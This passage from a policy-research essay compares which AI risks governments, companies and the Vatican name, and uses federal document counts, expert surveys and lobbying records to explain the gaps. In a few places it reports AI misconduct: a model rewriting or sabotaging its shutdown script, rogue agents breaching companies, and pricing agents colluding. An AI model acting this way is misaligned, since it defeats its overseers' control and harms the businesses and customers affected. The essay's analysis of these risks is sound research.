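The EU's total falls from 23 risks to 7 when the researchers count only those for which the AI Act has mandatory requirements. They attribute the difference to recitals, which name many risks without imposing duties. That probably explains most of it, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the 23 includes risks from the GDPR, which is binding, while the 7 covers the AI Act alone.

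The company policies together listed more risks than the government ones. Every company policy mentioned privacy violations, harassment and crime. Coverage of other subjects varied by company. Only OpenAI had a rule against deterring people from taking part in elections, and only the two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Baidu, forbade disrupting social order. Their policies covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's measures on generative AI. OpenAI had removed the entry on the military and warfare from its usage policies by 2024.

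All 16 company documents restrict what customers may do. Zeng and colleagues left out frontier safety policies because they wanted company rules they could compare with legal prohibitions. Their finding that companies name more risks than governments is therefore about customers' behaviour, and doesn't show that companies accept more limits on their own conduct.

### Harm to workers

Of the 24 documents, only Biden's executive order treated harm to workers as a risk in its own right. It said AI should not "worsen job quality, encourage undue worker surveillance", undermine workers' rights or cause harmful disruption to the labour force. Zeng and colleagues drew four detailed risks from this passage and found none of them in any company policy or in the European and Chinese rules.

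The result for job losses matches the EU AI Act, which does not address them. The result for surveillance is less convincing, because the Act classes AI that monitors staff as high-risk and bans most emotion recognition at work. A different reader could easily have counted those rules as protection against "undue worker surveillance". Zeng and colleagues presumably filed them under another heading, such as automated decision-making.

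They also describe the order as prohibiting harm to workers, which overstates its force. The order gave federal agencies about 150 tasks, and its passage on workers set out a principle to guide those agencies. It did not prohibit employers from replacing staff with software. Even so, the Biden administration wanted the public to notice this part of the order. *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) quotes the administration's announcement that the order "stands up for consumers and workers".

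President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the only text in the study with a separate category for harm to workers is no longer in force. The *AI Governance Handbook* lists Executive Order 14179 as its replacement, and Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026) describes a wider rollback of most Biden-era safety rules. TC260 has since added a plain warning about jobs to China's framework, but that framework is only guidance.

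### Breadth and depth in 684 federal documents

A much larger study by Hung and colleagues, from September 2026, covers 684 US federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that CSET maintains. The documents date from January 2020 to 20 January 2026 and include bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document as none, minimal or good on each of the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy.

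The researchers then calculated two figures for each risk. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention the risk. Depth is the share that reach "good" coverage among the documents that mention it.

Security flaws in AI systems have the greatest breadth, at 48.5%; the model found them in 332 of the 684 documents. Of those 332, 73 had good coverage, a depth of 22%. Environmental harm appears in 38 documents, a breadth of 5.6%, and two of those had good coverage, a depth of 5.3%. Federal documents mention security flaws about nine times as often as environmental harm and cover them well about 36 times as often.

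| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 40.1% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
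| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | None to measure |

Risks mentioned equally often can differ in how thoroughly documents address them. Toxic content, AI pursuing its own goals and environmental harm each appear in 38 documents, but 17 documents set out detailed measures against toxic content and only two do so for environmental harm.

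Two of the least-covered risks are devaluation of human effort and multi-agent risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines the first as the result of AI reproducing human creativity, which disrupts creative industries and reduces appreciation for human skills. For example, an illustrator might be unable to sell drawings that a model can imitate in seconds. Multi-agent risks come from interactions between AI systems. The pricing agents of two competing shops, for instance, might learn to keep prices high by not undercutting each other, even though nobody told them to collude.

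The depth figures for such rare risks mean very little. The figure for multi-agent risks is twice that for environmental harm, but only because one document out of nine covered them well. If the language model misread that document, the true figure is zero.

None of the 24 risks reaches a depth of 50%. Even for security flaws, nearly four out of five documents that raise them describe no detailed measures. Hung and colleagues think some of this brevity may be deliberate, because a short text leaves agencies free to adapt. It may also be symbolic, when officials acknowledge a risk without writing enforceable rules. They describe documents that may order a roadmap for dealing with security flaws but give no criteria for judging the result.

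The MIT AI Risk Initiative also mapped the whole archive of about 1,000 documents. The five risks found in the fewest documents were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm. This only weakly confirms the federal results, because the 684 federal documents make up most of the archive and the same language model scored all the documents.

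### How serious experts think these risks are

A risk might be rarely mentioned because it is unimportant. Comparing the counts with specialists' judgments can test this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, participants saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers.

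For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and companies would make cost-effective efforts.

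Assuming no new measures, the experts rated the severity of power centralization at an average of 3.47 out of 5, only 0.02 below the three highest risks, and put its chance of catastrophe at 18%. Yet 663 of the 684 federal documents don't mention this risk.

The experts' estimates for a world with cost-effective measures make the mismatch clearer:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with measures | Federal documents that mention it |
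|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 123 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 112 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 38 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 36 |
| Power centralization | 11% | 21 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 9% | 38 |
| Competitive dynamics | 7% | 251 |

(The count for weapons may really belong to fraud, which has 160 mentions, because an appendix to the federal study prints the two definitions under each other's names. Either number is far above the 38 for environmental harm.)

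The experts thought environmental harm as likely to end in catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks. They expected cost-effective measures to reduce the chance of catastrophe from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers, but only from 18% to 11% for power centralization. One participant called power centralization perhaps "the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to profit from it. Saeri and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards on models cannot solve problems of this kind, which belong to areas such as competition policy and labour protection.

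Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with the industries that the experts considered most exposed. The experts rated finance and insurance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud, but only 20% of the federal documents that discuss AI-assisted fraud mention the financial sector. The researchers warn that vulnerability ratings and document counts measure different things, so the comparison can rank mismatches but cannot show how large a gap is. The same caution applies to the table above.

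The probabilities also need careful reading because a loss of $100 billion is a far lower threshold than a million deaths. Lost wages alone could reach $100 billion, so an expert could predict a "catastrophe" from unemployment without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues accept that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have imagined quite different routes to the same level of harm.

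The choice of experts probably raised the numbers too. Participants rated the severity only of risks in their own field, and people who have spent years studying a danger may well worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with accurate track records do. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and about 79% of the participants came from Europe or North America.

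The result for power centralization is better supported than most because it doesn't depend only on specialists. Saeri and colleagues also asked every participant to choose three main concerns from the full list. About 24% chose power centralization, making it second to weapons and cyberattacks, which 27% chose.

The survey cannot show whether the federal documents are wrong to omit AI welfare entirely. Its severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems, so the researchers told participants to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main figures and warned against taking the low ratings as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

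### Labour and intellectual property

Labour also looks marginal in an analysis published by Global Trade Alert, which matched the policy areas in governments' AI rules with the five AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Rules on transparency and regulatory compliance helped implement all five principles, while competition, intellectual property and labour law each helped implement only one.

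The result on labour fits the two counts above. Zeng and colleagues found that one document out of 24 covered harm to workers, and Hung and colleagues found that about one in 19 covered inequality and worse jobs.

The MIT counts can't confirm the result on intellectual property, because the taxonomy has no subdomain for copyright and no single number shows how often lawmakers have dealt with the subject. A bill to stop developers from training models on songs without permission might go under devaluation of human effort. A bill about stolen trade secrets would go under privacy, whose definition includes the loss of confidential intellectual property.

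Competition law is an obvious tool against concentrated corporate power, so its narrow role in the analysis is consistent with the low count for power centralization in the federal documents. But this evidence is indirect, because labour would look marginal in this analysis even if a government had a dozen strict labour rules that all served the same principle.

### How far to trust the counts

The MIT counts depend on how a language model classified the documents. The Initiative's researchers chose the model after comparing several models with human experts on only six documents. It tends to give documents too much credit for governance-related language, so the high counts are less reliable than the low ones. Some of the 267 documents counted as discussing governance failure may only describe an oversight board. The model is unlikely to have missed hundreds of passages about concentrated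 power, since it tends to find too much rather than too little.

Hung and colleagues gave every document the same weight, so a bill that never came to a vote counts as much as a major executive order. The totals also combine proposed and enacted texts. The researchers therefore say they are mostly measuring attention. Including proposed texts makes the result more striking for the rarest risks. A member of Congress can easily introduce a bill on almost any subject, so the difficulty of passing laws can't fully explain why these risks are so seldom mentioned.

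The counts also go out of date. The federal study stops in January 2026, before the breaches by rogue AI agents that preceded the government's testing scheme in August. Multi-agent risks may appear in more documents now, although lawmaking is slow. Some enacted texts in the study took more than a year to pass, including one that took 664 days.

The American results don't apply to other countries. US federal documents barely cover the dangers of interacting AI systems, for example, but the framework from China's TC260 covers chains of failures in groups of machines. AGORA consists mainly of English-language texts from the United States, and the federal study also leaves out state laws, such as California's rules for frontier developers.

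None of these studies includes religious documents. The Vatican discusses job losses and the power of AI companies, so the low counts for these subjects apply to governments and companies, not to every institution that has written about AI. But adding *Antiqua et Nova* and *Magnifica Humanitas* to a collection of 684 documents would barely change the percentages, because each would count once, the same as a bill that never reached a vote.

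## Why does an institution's position shape the risks it sees?

Counting shows that few policy documents mention harm to workers or concentrated power, but it doesn't explain why. The institution may have lacked the authority to regulate the risk, adapted an older text that omitted it, had no way to test for it, or been a source of it. Or perhaps nobody harmed by the risk took part in the drafting. Each of these five explanations predicts different gaps, and each is wrong about at least one important case.

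### Legal competence

Institutions tend to list the risks that the law lets them regulate. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the AI Act rests mainly on the power to harmonise rules for the single market. This helps explain why the Act largely covers AI products and services and omits national security, which the treaties leave to the member states.

The EU's legal powers don't explain why the AI Act does so little about environmental damage. The EU has wide powers over the environment and uses them to regulate areas as different as bathing water and car exhausts, but the firmest environmental duty in the AI Act is that model developers record their energy use.

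The explanation also doesn't account for omissions by institutions that need no legal power to name a risk. NIST's voluntary guidance leaves out loss of control, and the Vatican's moral teaching leaves out AI-assisted hacking. An AI company has far more control over its own data centres than over terrorists, yet its safety policy covers terrorists' use of AI and leaves out the data centres' electricity use.

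### Inherited templates

Drafters usually adapt existing rules or ideas. The EU's legislators borrowed from product safety law, under which a lift or a toy has to pass an assessment before sale. China's chatbot standard grew out of rules for online content. NIST organised its AI framework around a few functions, as it had done for cybersecurity. Anthropic loosely modelled the levels in its first safety policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The Vatican started from its doctrine of the human person.

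An AI framework modelled on older regulation tends to inherit its gaps. An inspector who certifies a lift checks whether it might fall, not whether lift attendants will lose their jobs, so an AI law modelled on product certification has no obvious place for unemployment, or for a model that becomes dangerous before anyone sells it. Content rules cover what a system publishes but not what else it does. Biosafety rules are designed to contain dangerous things, which suits weapons knowledge much better than a pleasant product that slowly isolates its users.

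But drafters can go beyond their institution's usual approach when they want to. China's internet regulator, which specialises in content, wrote binding rules on emotional dependence. TC260, a cybersecurity committee, included unemployment and human survival in its framework. The EU's legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, which have no single intended use for a product inspector to examine.

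### Measurability

Institutions may leave out a risk because they can't test for it. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk include whether it can be measured, and NIST limited its 2024 list to risks with existing evidence. If so, their frameworks are likely to leave out slow, diffuse harms, such as declining trust between people or a company's growing influence over politics.

Measurability alone does not explain which risks the safety policies include. They leave out electricity use, although any meter can measure it. OpenAI's policy also keeps parts of loss of control as research subjects, even though OpenAI cannot measure them rigorously.

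Whether a risk can be measured also depends on earlier choices about what to study. Scale AI's DualChem test, for example, covers chemistry because the US government chose that subject. If officials had been equally worried about lonely people becoming dependent on chatbots, and had paid for years of research on it, that risk might look measurable too. So institutions are sometimes sincere when they say they can't measure a risk, but the reason they can't is an earlier lack of interest in studying it.

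### Self-interest

Institutions rarely list themselves as a source of risk. TC260 doesn't warn about surveillance by the Chinese police, AI companies set no threshold for their own power, and the Vatican's note has no section on AI in confession.

An institution's position can shape the risks it sees without any bad faith. In *Risk and Blame*, the anthropologist Mary Douglas (1992) argued that communities spontaneously select dangers in ways that support how they are already organised. In her example, a woman has died. In one community, the mourners conclude she broke a taboo, and they carry out a purification. In another, they say a rival had stronger magic, and the dead woman's family seeks compensation or revenge. In a third, they blame a traitor serving an outside enemy, and the whole community punishes him. Each community has a fixed stock of acceptable causes, and each cause calls for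 a particular response.

Douglas thought modern societies do much the same with pollution and other technological dangers. AI frameworks fit this idea fairly well. TC260 blames "certain countries" for cutting off chip supplies, AI companies prepare for malicious customers and models that don't follow instructions, and the Vatican blames how people regard machines and one another. In each case, the remedy is something the institution already does: supervision for the Chinese state, testing for the companies, and teaching for the Church.

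Douglas had developed the argument a decade earlier in *Risk and Culture*, written with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They asked how people decide which dangers to guard against, since nobody can attend to them all. Their answer, quoted in the legal scholar Dan Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, was that each way of life "has its own typical risk portfolio". For example, people who like free enterprise tend to dismiss environmental warnings because believing them would justify restrictions on business, while those who resent commerce find the same warnings easy to believe.

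According to the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1982 review in The New York Review of Books, Douglas and Wildavsky's book divides American society into a "center" of powerful institutions and a "border" of protest groups. The center expects the future to resemble the past. A protest group is voluntary and can easily fall apart, so it needs a threat big enough to hold its members together, and global, irreversible damage serves that purpose well.

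AI companies are hard to fit into this theory. They are among the richest organisations in the world, which should put them in the complacent centre, but their safety policies are about mass death and machines that people can't control. A defender of the theory could answer that many of their founders and safety researchers came from a small movement that worried about AI long before it was profitable. That may well be true, but the theory doesn't predict much if it can place the same company in the centre or on the border depending on what the company fears.

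More fundamentally, Hacking called the book a collection of anecdotes combined with a "scanty and ill-tested theoretical map", and he objected that some pollution is real. Among the Hima, a cattle-herding people in Uganda, anyone who has eaten vegetables must fast before drinking milk, for fear of harming the cows. Breaking this rule wouldn't harm the cows, but industrial pollutants do make people ill. Similarly, if an AI model has rewritten its shutdown script, it did so regardless of how TC260 is organised, and someone who writes about the incident may simply be well informed.

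Surveys have given the theory weak support at best. *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris, 1998) asked 1,022 people about 20 risks and found that cultural outlook explained at most 6% of the variation in their answers. The paper stresses that the fault may lie in the questionnaire rather than the theory. Kahan describes one such fault in early surveys, which measured each outlook separately, so the same person could score highly as both an egalitarian and a believer in hierarchy. The theory makes no definite prediction about what such a person fears. Kahan's own scales avoid this problem. Critics have also linked the theory to climate science denial, a charge that *Cultural Theory's contributions to climate science* (Verweij, Ney and Thompson, 2022) rejects.

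These surveys tested individuals, not the institutions that produce frameworks. Douglas, in *How Institutions Think*, warned against treating institutions as if they had minds or purposes of their own. The people who work in an institution come to share categories that make some thoughts easier than others. A safety engineer who tests models will naturally think of a risk as something a model does.

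The EU AI Act is the best evidence that self-interest doesn't always explain which risks an institution sees. Governments wrote much of it, and it restricts their own use of AI in policing, migration, courts and welfare. But they kept national security, which they cared about most, outside the Act. Anthropic's advice that controls on insiders should extend to its own chief executive is a smaller exception.

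### Keeping an issue off the agenda

An author who wants to avoid a subject will find it easier if nobody raises it than if they have to argue against it and win. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), the American political scientists Bachrach and Baratz complained that their colleagues looked for power only where people made decisions. They thought power also works through "nondecision-making", in which dominant values, accepted procedures and existing power relations stop a grievance from becoming an issue that somebody must decide.

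One example is a small town whose school administrators had serious complaints. Rural values dominated the town, most of its leaders were not professionals, and it traditionally decided everything unanimously. The administrators saw that they would lose, so they kept quiet. Anyone who read the minutes of the town's meetings would have concluded that the administrators were content.

Bachrach and Baratz distinguish a nondecision from a decision not to act. The EU's legislators made a decision when they considered whether the AI Act should cover armies and chose to exclude them. A nondecision leaves no such record of a choice, so critics said nobody could study one. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can still observe the grievance outside the meeting and the rules and habits that keep it out.

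Wolfinger objected in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) that the data needed to study nondecisions are hard or impossible to get, and that even the data researchers could collect would not support sensible conclusions about who holds power. He also argued that Bachrach and Baratz had later stretched the definition of a nondecision so far that a decision-maker seemed to commit one every time he won. Geoffrey Debnam added in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that Bachrach and Baratz had confused deliberate covert control with a general bias that nobody controls.

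Debnam's distinction between control and bias is useful for analyzing AI frameworks. A company that persuades drafters to drop a risk is exercising control. If a committee consists entirely of engineers and none of them thinks of translators' jobs, the omission reflects only bias. The risk is missing from the text in both cases, and only evidence about the drafting can show which one occurred.

### Who drafted the EU's Code of Practice

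The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is unusually well documented, though mostly by campaigners. The Commission appointed 13 experts to write it, and some 1,000 participants could give feedback, according to Euronews (2025). *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, uses interviews with insiders and confidential lobby papers to describe how unequal access to the drafting was.

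Companies that develop models attended special workshops with the chairs of the working groups. About 350 other organisations, including rights groups, academics and small businesses, could not attend, and insiders said these organisations never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when there was little left to change.

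The voting system is close to what Bachrach and Baratz described. Suppose a writers' association wanted to ask about a problem that affects only translators. It would need votes from people who had never heard of the problem, and it couldn't easily find allies, because the organisers didn't share a full list of participants. One representative wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards.

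The participants fought openly over discrimination, so it was not a silent omission of this kind. The second draft required developers to assess a first tier of risks and made a second tier, which included threats to democracy and the environment, optional. Google and Microsoft each sent EU governments a paper asking, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional tier, and the third draft moved it. The members of the European Parliament who had led its work on the AI Act protested that assessing several systemic risks had suddenly become "entirely voluntary" (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). Reporters Without Borders left the process.

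This is good evidence that the companies wanted the change, but weaker evidence that they caused it. The Act's narrow definition of systemic risk also gave the drafters a respectable legal reason for the change, so they could have made it without any lobbying. The final Code required assessment of harmful manipulation three months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, so it did not simply follow the industry's preferences. Records showing when the drafters first planned to move discrimination, and who had written to them by then, would help settle the question.

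The campaigners also objected to the consultants whom the Commission hired to help run the process. One of the three firms had won a Microsoft partner award, and all three had business links with model developers. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. A summary can leave out a concern before any drafter reads it, but the investigation has no example of this. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest.

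The companies saw the process differently. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers, and in number they did. A lobby paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, says members of civil society led the working groups and calls the draft rules overly prescriptive.

### Lobbying beyond the Code

Lobbying on the Act itself began earlier. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) reports that companies argued from the start that developers should be allowed to assess their own high-risk systems, and that industry representatives dominated the Commission's expert group. Later that year, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) described a push, backed by major member states, to limit the rules on the models behind products like ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025),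 lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared that the EU would weaken it to satisfy US companies and the Trump administration.

*Innovation or irrelevance*, by the research group SOMO, puts the five largest US technology companies' spending on influencing EU technology rules at more than €35 million in 2025. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) reports campaigners' claims that the Digital Omnibus proposal repeated the industry's lobbying messages. Apple, TikTok and several trade associations have rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims about their lobbying, in responses collected in the Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

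American evidence gives less support to a simple lobbying explanation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to test whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence that nobody else could match. It found that, for comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

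Tran and colleagues measured only what people submitted in writing, not what agencies did with it or what companies said in private meetings. They also left out 10,452 short comments, about four-fifths of them from individuals, so a proofreader who wrote one paragraph about losing her work to AI would not be in the data.

Someone who comments without data might not have much effect on an agency. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which former officials of the US environmental regulator said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A comment procedure can therefore be open to everyone and still favour harms that somebody has already measured.

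There seems to be no published study of whose views prevail in China's standards committees. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 published version 2.0 of its framework jointly with the national computer emergency response centre, and the acknowledgements list technical organisations close to the government, research laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Both publishers answer to the internet regulator.

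A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also helped to draft the separate chatbot standard, which places no limits on police use of AI. This fits the explanation that a framework's omissions depend on who takes part in drafting it. But the same explanation implies that a group of engineers, officials and companies would overlook workers, and version 2.0 includes a plain warning about jobs.

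### What happens when the position changes

A single list of risks is compatible with all five explanations, so changes over time make a better test. If position matters, an institution's list should change when its political mandate or legal duties change, whereas a list driven by evidence alone should change only when somebody learns something new. Douglas made a similar prediction about social groups, writing that when a position changes, "new foregrounds emerge and old worries are backgrounded".

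NIST is the clearest example of an institution given a new mandate. The White House told it to remove three subjects from its framework without citing any finding that they had become less important. Politics, rather than evidence, prompted the instruction. But NIST had not published a revision by August 2026, so the case shows only that a new government will try to change which subjects a framework covers.

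OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't track persuasion, but its document on legal compliance names manipulation. Both were in force in 2026, and OpenAI had the same knowledge of its models for each, so the demands of the EU's Code can explain the difference, but evidence can't.

TC260 is the best evidence against the idea that an institution's position shapes the risks it sees. It has had the same supervisor since 2024, but its list of risks has grown with the technology. Sheehan and Singer connect the additions in version 2.0 to the spread of open models and the arrival of reasoning models. Version 3.0 added reported incidents of models misbehaving. If TC260 had listed only the risks that suited its position, it would have had no need to revise its account of loss of control so often.

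Yet none of the three versions covers surveillance by the Chinese state, a long-standing and well-documented practice. The pattern suggests that TC260 revises its list in response to evidence, but only within limits set by its position. A committee under the internet regulator can publish the finding that models sabotage shutdown scripts. It would find it harder to publish what the police do with facial recognition, even though it could learn this just as easily.

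These comparisons can't isolate the effect of an institution's position, because mandates often change in response to new evidence. The White House, for example, completed its testing scheme weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. From outside, a government reacting to a real danger can look just like one following a political fashion. Cases like OpenAI's are the most informative because the same author writes for two purposes with the same evidence.

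### Seeing a risk and leaving it to someone else

An omission may simply be good administration, though all five explanations treat it as something that needs explaining. An institution can see a risk clearly and leave it to a body with more expertise, stronger powers or a better claim to decide. Few people would want OpenAI to set employment policy, or NIST to negotiate an arms treaty. If every framework covered every risk, companies would face several sets of rules for the same harm, and any regulator could assume another was dealing with the harm.

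The Digital Omnibus's treatment of machinery is a model example of a deliberate omission, because the legislators named the regulation that would take over and set a date.

Most frameworks don't explain their omissions, so the first place to check whether a risk was left to another body or overlooked is the drafting record. People who leave a risk to another body usually know which body it is, and somebody will have mentioned it in a memo, a debate or a reply to a public comment. If a trade union wrote to ask why job losses were missing and the drafters answered that the labour ministry was preparing a law, they had seen the risk. If they had no answer, or never received such a letter, it is more likely that they overlooked the risk.

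The EU had laws against discrimination long before the AI Act, but legislators still required developers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias. An existing law was evidently not enough by itself to keep a risk out of the Act. Anyone who says the Act omits job loss because employment law already covers it has to explain why legislators treated discrimination differently.

An institution's later actions may best reveal whether it left out a risk because another body is better placed to handle it. If a company says its own economic power is a matter for competition authorities, it should accept their investigations and perhaps support giving them more staff. If it instead lobbies to limit their powers, it is trying to make sure that no better-placed body exists. Similarly, a state that leaves military AI to international law can show that it is sincere by helping to write new rules.

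Drafters of the same framework can also have different reasons for leaving out a risk. Some of the legislators who excluded national security from the AI Act probably believed that the EU treaties required it. The French government wanted the exclusion to be wide enough to allow AI surveillance in public places. They voted for the same clause, and readers can't tell from its wording which of them had the better reason.

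## Is a risk missing from a framework also unregulated?

If an institution leaves out a risk because another law covers it, that law has to cover the form the harm takes when AI causes it. Older laws apply to AI more often than one might expect, because most of them bind an employer or company whatever tools it uses. They work less well when victims can't see the harm or when it builds up from many small decisions.

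### Privacy, jobs and discrimination

The three main frontier safety policies have no threshold for privacy, but AI companies still have to obey data protection law. Under the EU's GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, and people can ask to see, correct or delete what it holds about them. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks.

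The GDPR fits databases better than AI models. If a hospital's records wrongly list a patient as HIV-positive, a clerk can correct the entry. A model that has learned the same false claim has no entry to correct, because its knowledge is spread across billions of numbers. The company running the model can block the answer, but the claim may still be in the model. Models can also infer facts that nobody gave them. A man might upload his ex-wife's holiday photos and ask where she lives now. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it might not apply to him, though it would apply to the company.

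This protection also has political limits. The Centre for Future Generations describes a 2025 case in Bonn in which someone asked a service provider whether US agencies had accessed their data. EU law gave the person a right to know, but the provider said US secrecy rules barred it from answering, and the court accepted this. An American AI company might refuse to answer for the same reason.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a European network of digital rights groups and eight other organisations, warns that another proposed law, the Data Omnibus, could create new exceptions for using sensitive data to develop AI. One could apply when removing the data would be disproportionately difficult. A company that leaves privacy to the law may therefore be relying on protections that are about to weaken.

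Labour law covers only part of what the EU AI Act leaves out about jobs. Under an EU directive, an employer planning collective redundancies must consult workers' representatives about ways to avoid or reduce them, and must notify a public authority. This applies whether the cause is AI or a fall in sales. French law also requires the employer to try to retrain staff and find them other posts first, but it lists technological change among the valid grounds for dismissal. These rules affect how a company replaces people with AI but don't forbid it.

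Much of AI's effect on jobs could fall outside these rules. A publisher that stops sending work to forty freelance translators has not dismissed anyone, and neither has a bank that stops hiring junior analysts. Under one of the directive's thresholds, an office with 90 staff can also dismiss nine of them within a month without collective consultation. Labour law mostly protects people from their own employer's decisions, so it helps little if every employer stops needing the same skill.

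EDRi objects that the machinery regulation, which replaces the AI Act's main rules for AI in machinery, covers product safety and was not designed to address bias, surveillance or the monitoring of workers. A packing machine, for example, might set an exhausting pace without injuring anyone. Whether the new rules prevent this depends on AI requirements the Commission has not yet written.

In the United States, the federal government has changed its guidance on discrimination, but the main statute, the Civil Rights Act of 1964, is still in force. It forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, whether a manager or a computer program rejects the applicant. It also covers unintentional discrimination, so if a test screens out far more women than men, the employer must show that the test is necessary for the job. This "disparate impact" rule is especially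 important for AI, because a hiring model is more likely to pick up a bias from past decisions than to be programmed to reject women.

The federal government now does less to enforce that rule. In January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its AI guidance from its website. In April, President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, but few know that software rejected them, and fewer know how it treated other applicants. Derek Mobley sued Workday after applying for more than 100 jobs through its software. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other older applicants.

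Some state and local laws deal with AI directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools, but only for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit might not reveal that a tool rejects older people. An applicant's protection therefore depends partly on where the job is. That protection may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

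### A listed risk without a duty

A framework can also name a risk without giving anyone an enforceable right. TC260 warns that AI reduces demand for traditional work, but a translator in Shanghai who loses her job to a model can't use that warning against her employer.

China's Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, would help a worker who loses her job to AI more than TC260's framework would. The law allows mass redundancies after a major technological innovation only if the company still needs to cut staff after changing their contracts. The company must also explain its plans to the union or the staff 30 days in advance and report them to the labour authorities. The worker would have these rights even if TC260's framework did not mention jobs. Workers in the EU have similar rights, although the AI Act leaves out the risk of job losses.

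The EU's postponed duties for hiring tools leave a similar gap for now, and the legislators have permanently weakened another duty. Staff who don't understand an AI system may trust it too much, so the AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, argues in its recitals that such a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. Companies now have to take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to ensure any particular level.

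A short training video might be enough to comply, even if a welfare officer who watched it still accepted every score the system produced. EDRi objects that weaker training leaves staff less able to challenge AI in areas such as welfare and policing.

### From Grok's images to a ban

In late 2025, reports emerged that people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says the images then flooded X.

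Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, on the weekend of 10 January, according to Berry (2026), in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*. By 3 February, authorities in 13 jurisdictions had blocked the chatbot, opened investigations, demanded changes or issued warnings, going by the Reuters round-up in The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). Many of them relied on laws that were not about AI:

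| Jurisdiction | What the authorities did | Law or scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok | Anti-pornography law |
| United Kingdom | Opened two investigations | Online safety and data protection law |
| European Union | Investigated X | Digital Services Act |
| France | Searched X's Paris office | Criminal law |
| Italy | Warned that such images could be illegal | Privacy and criminal law |
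| Canada | Widened an existing investigation | Privacy law |
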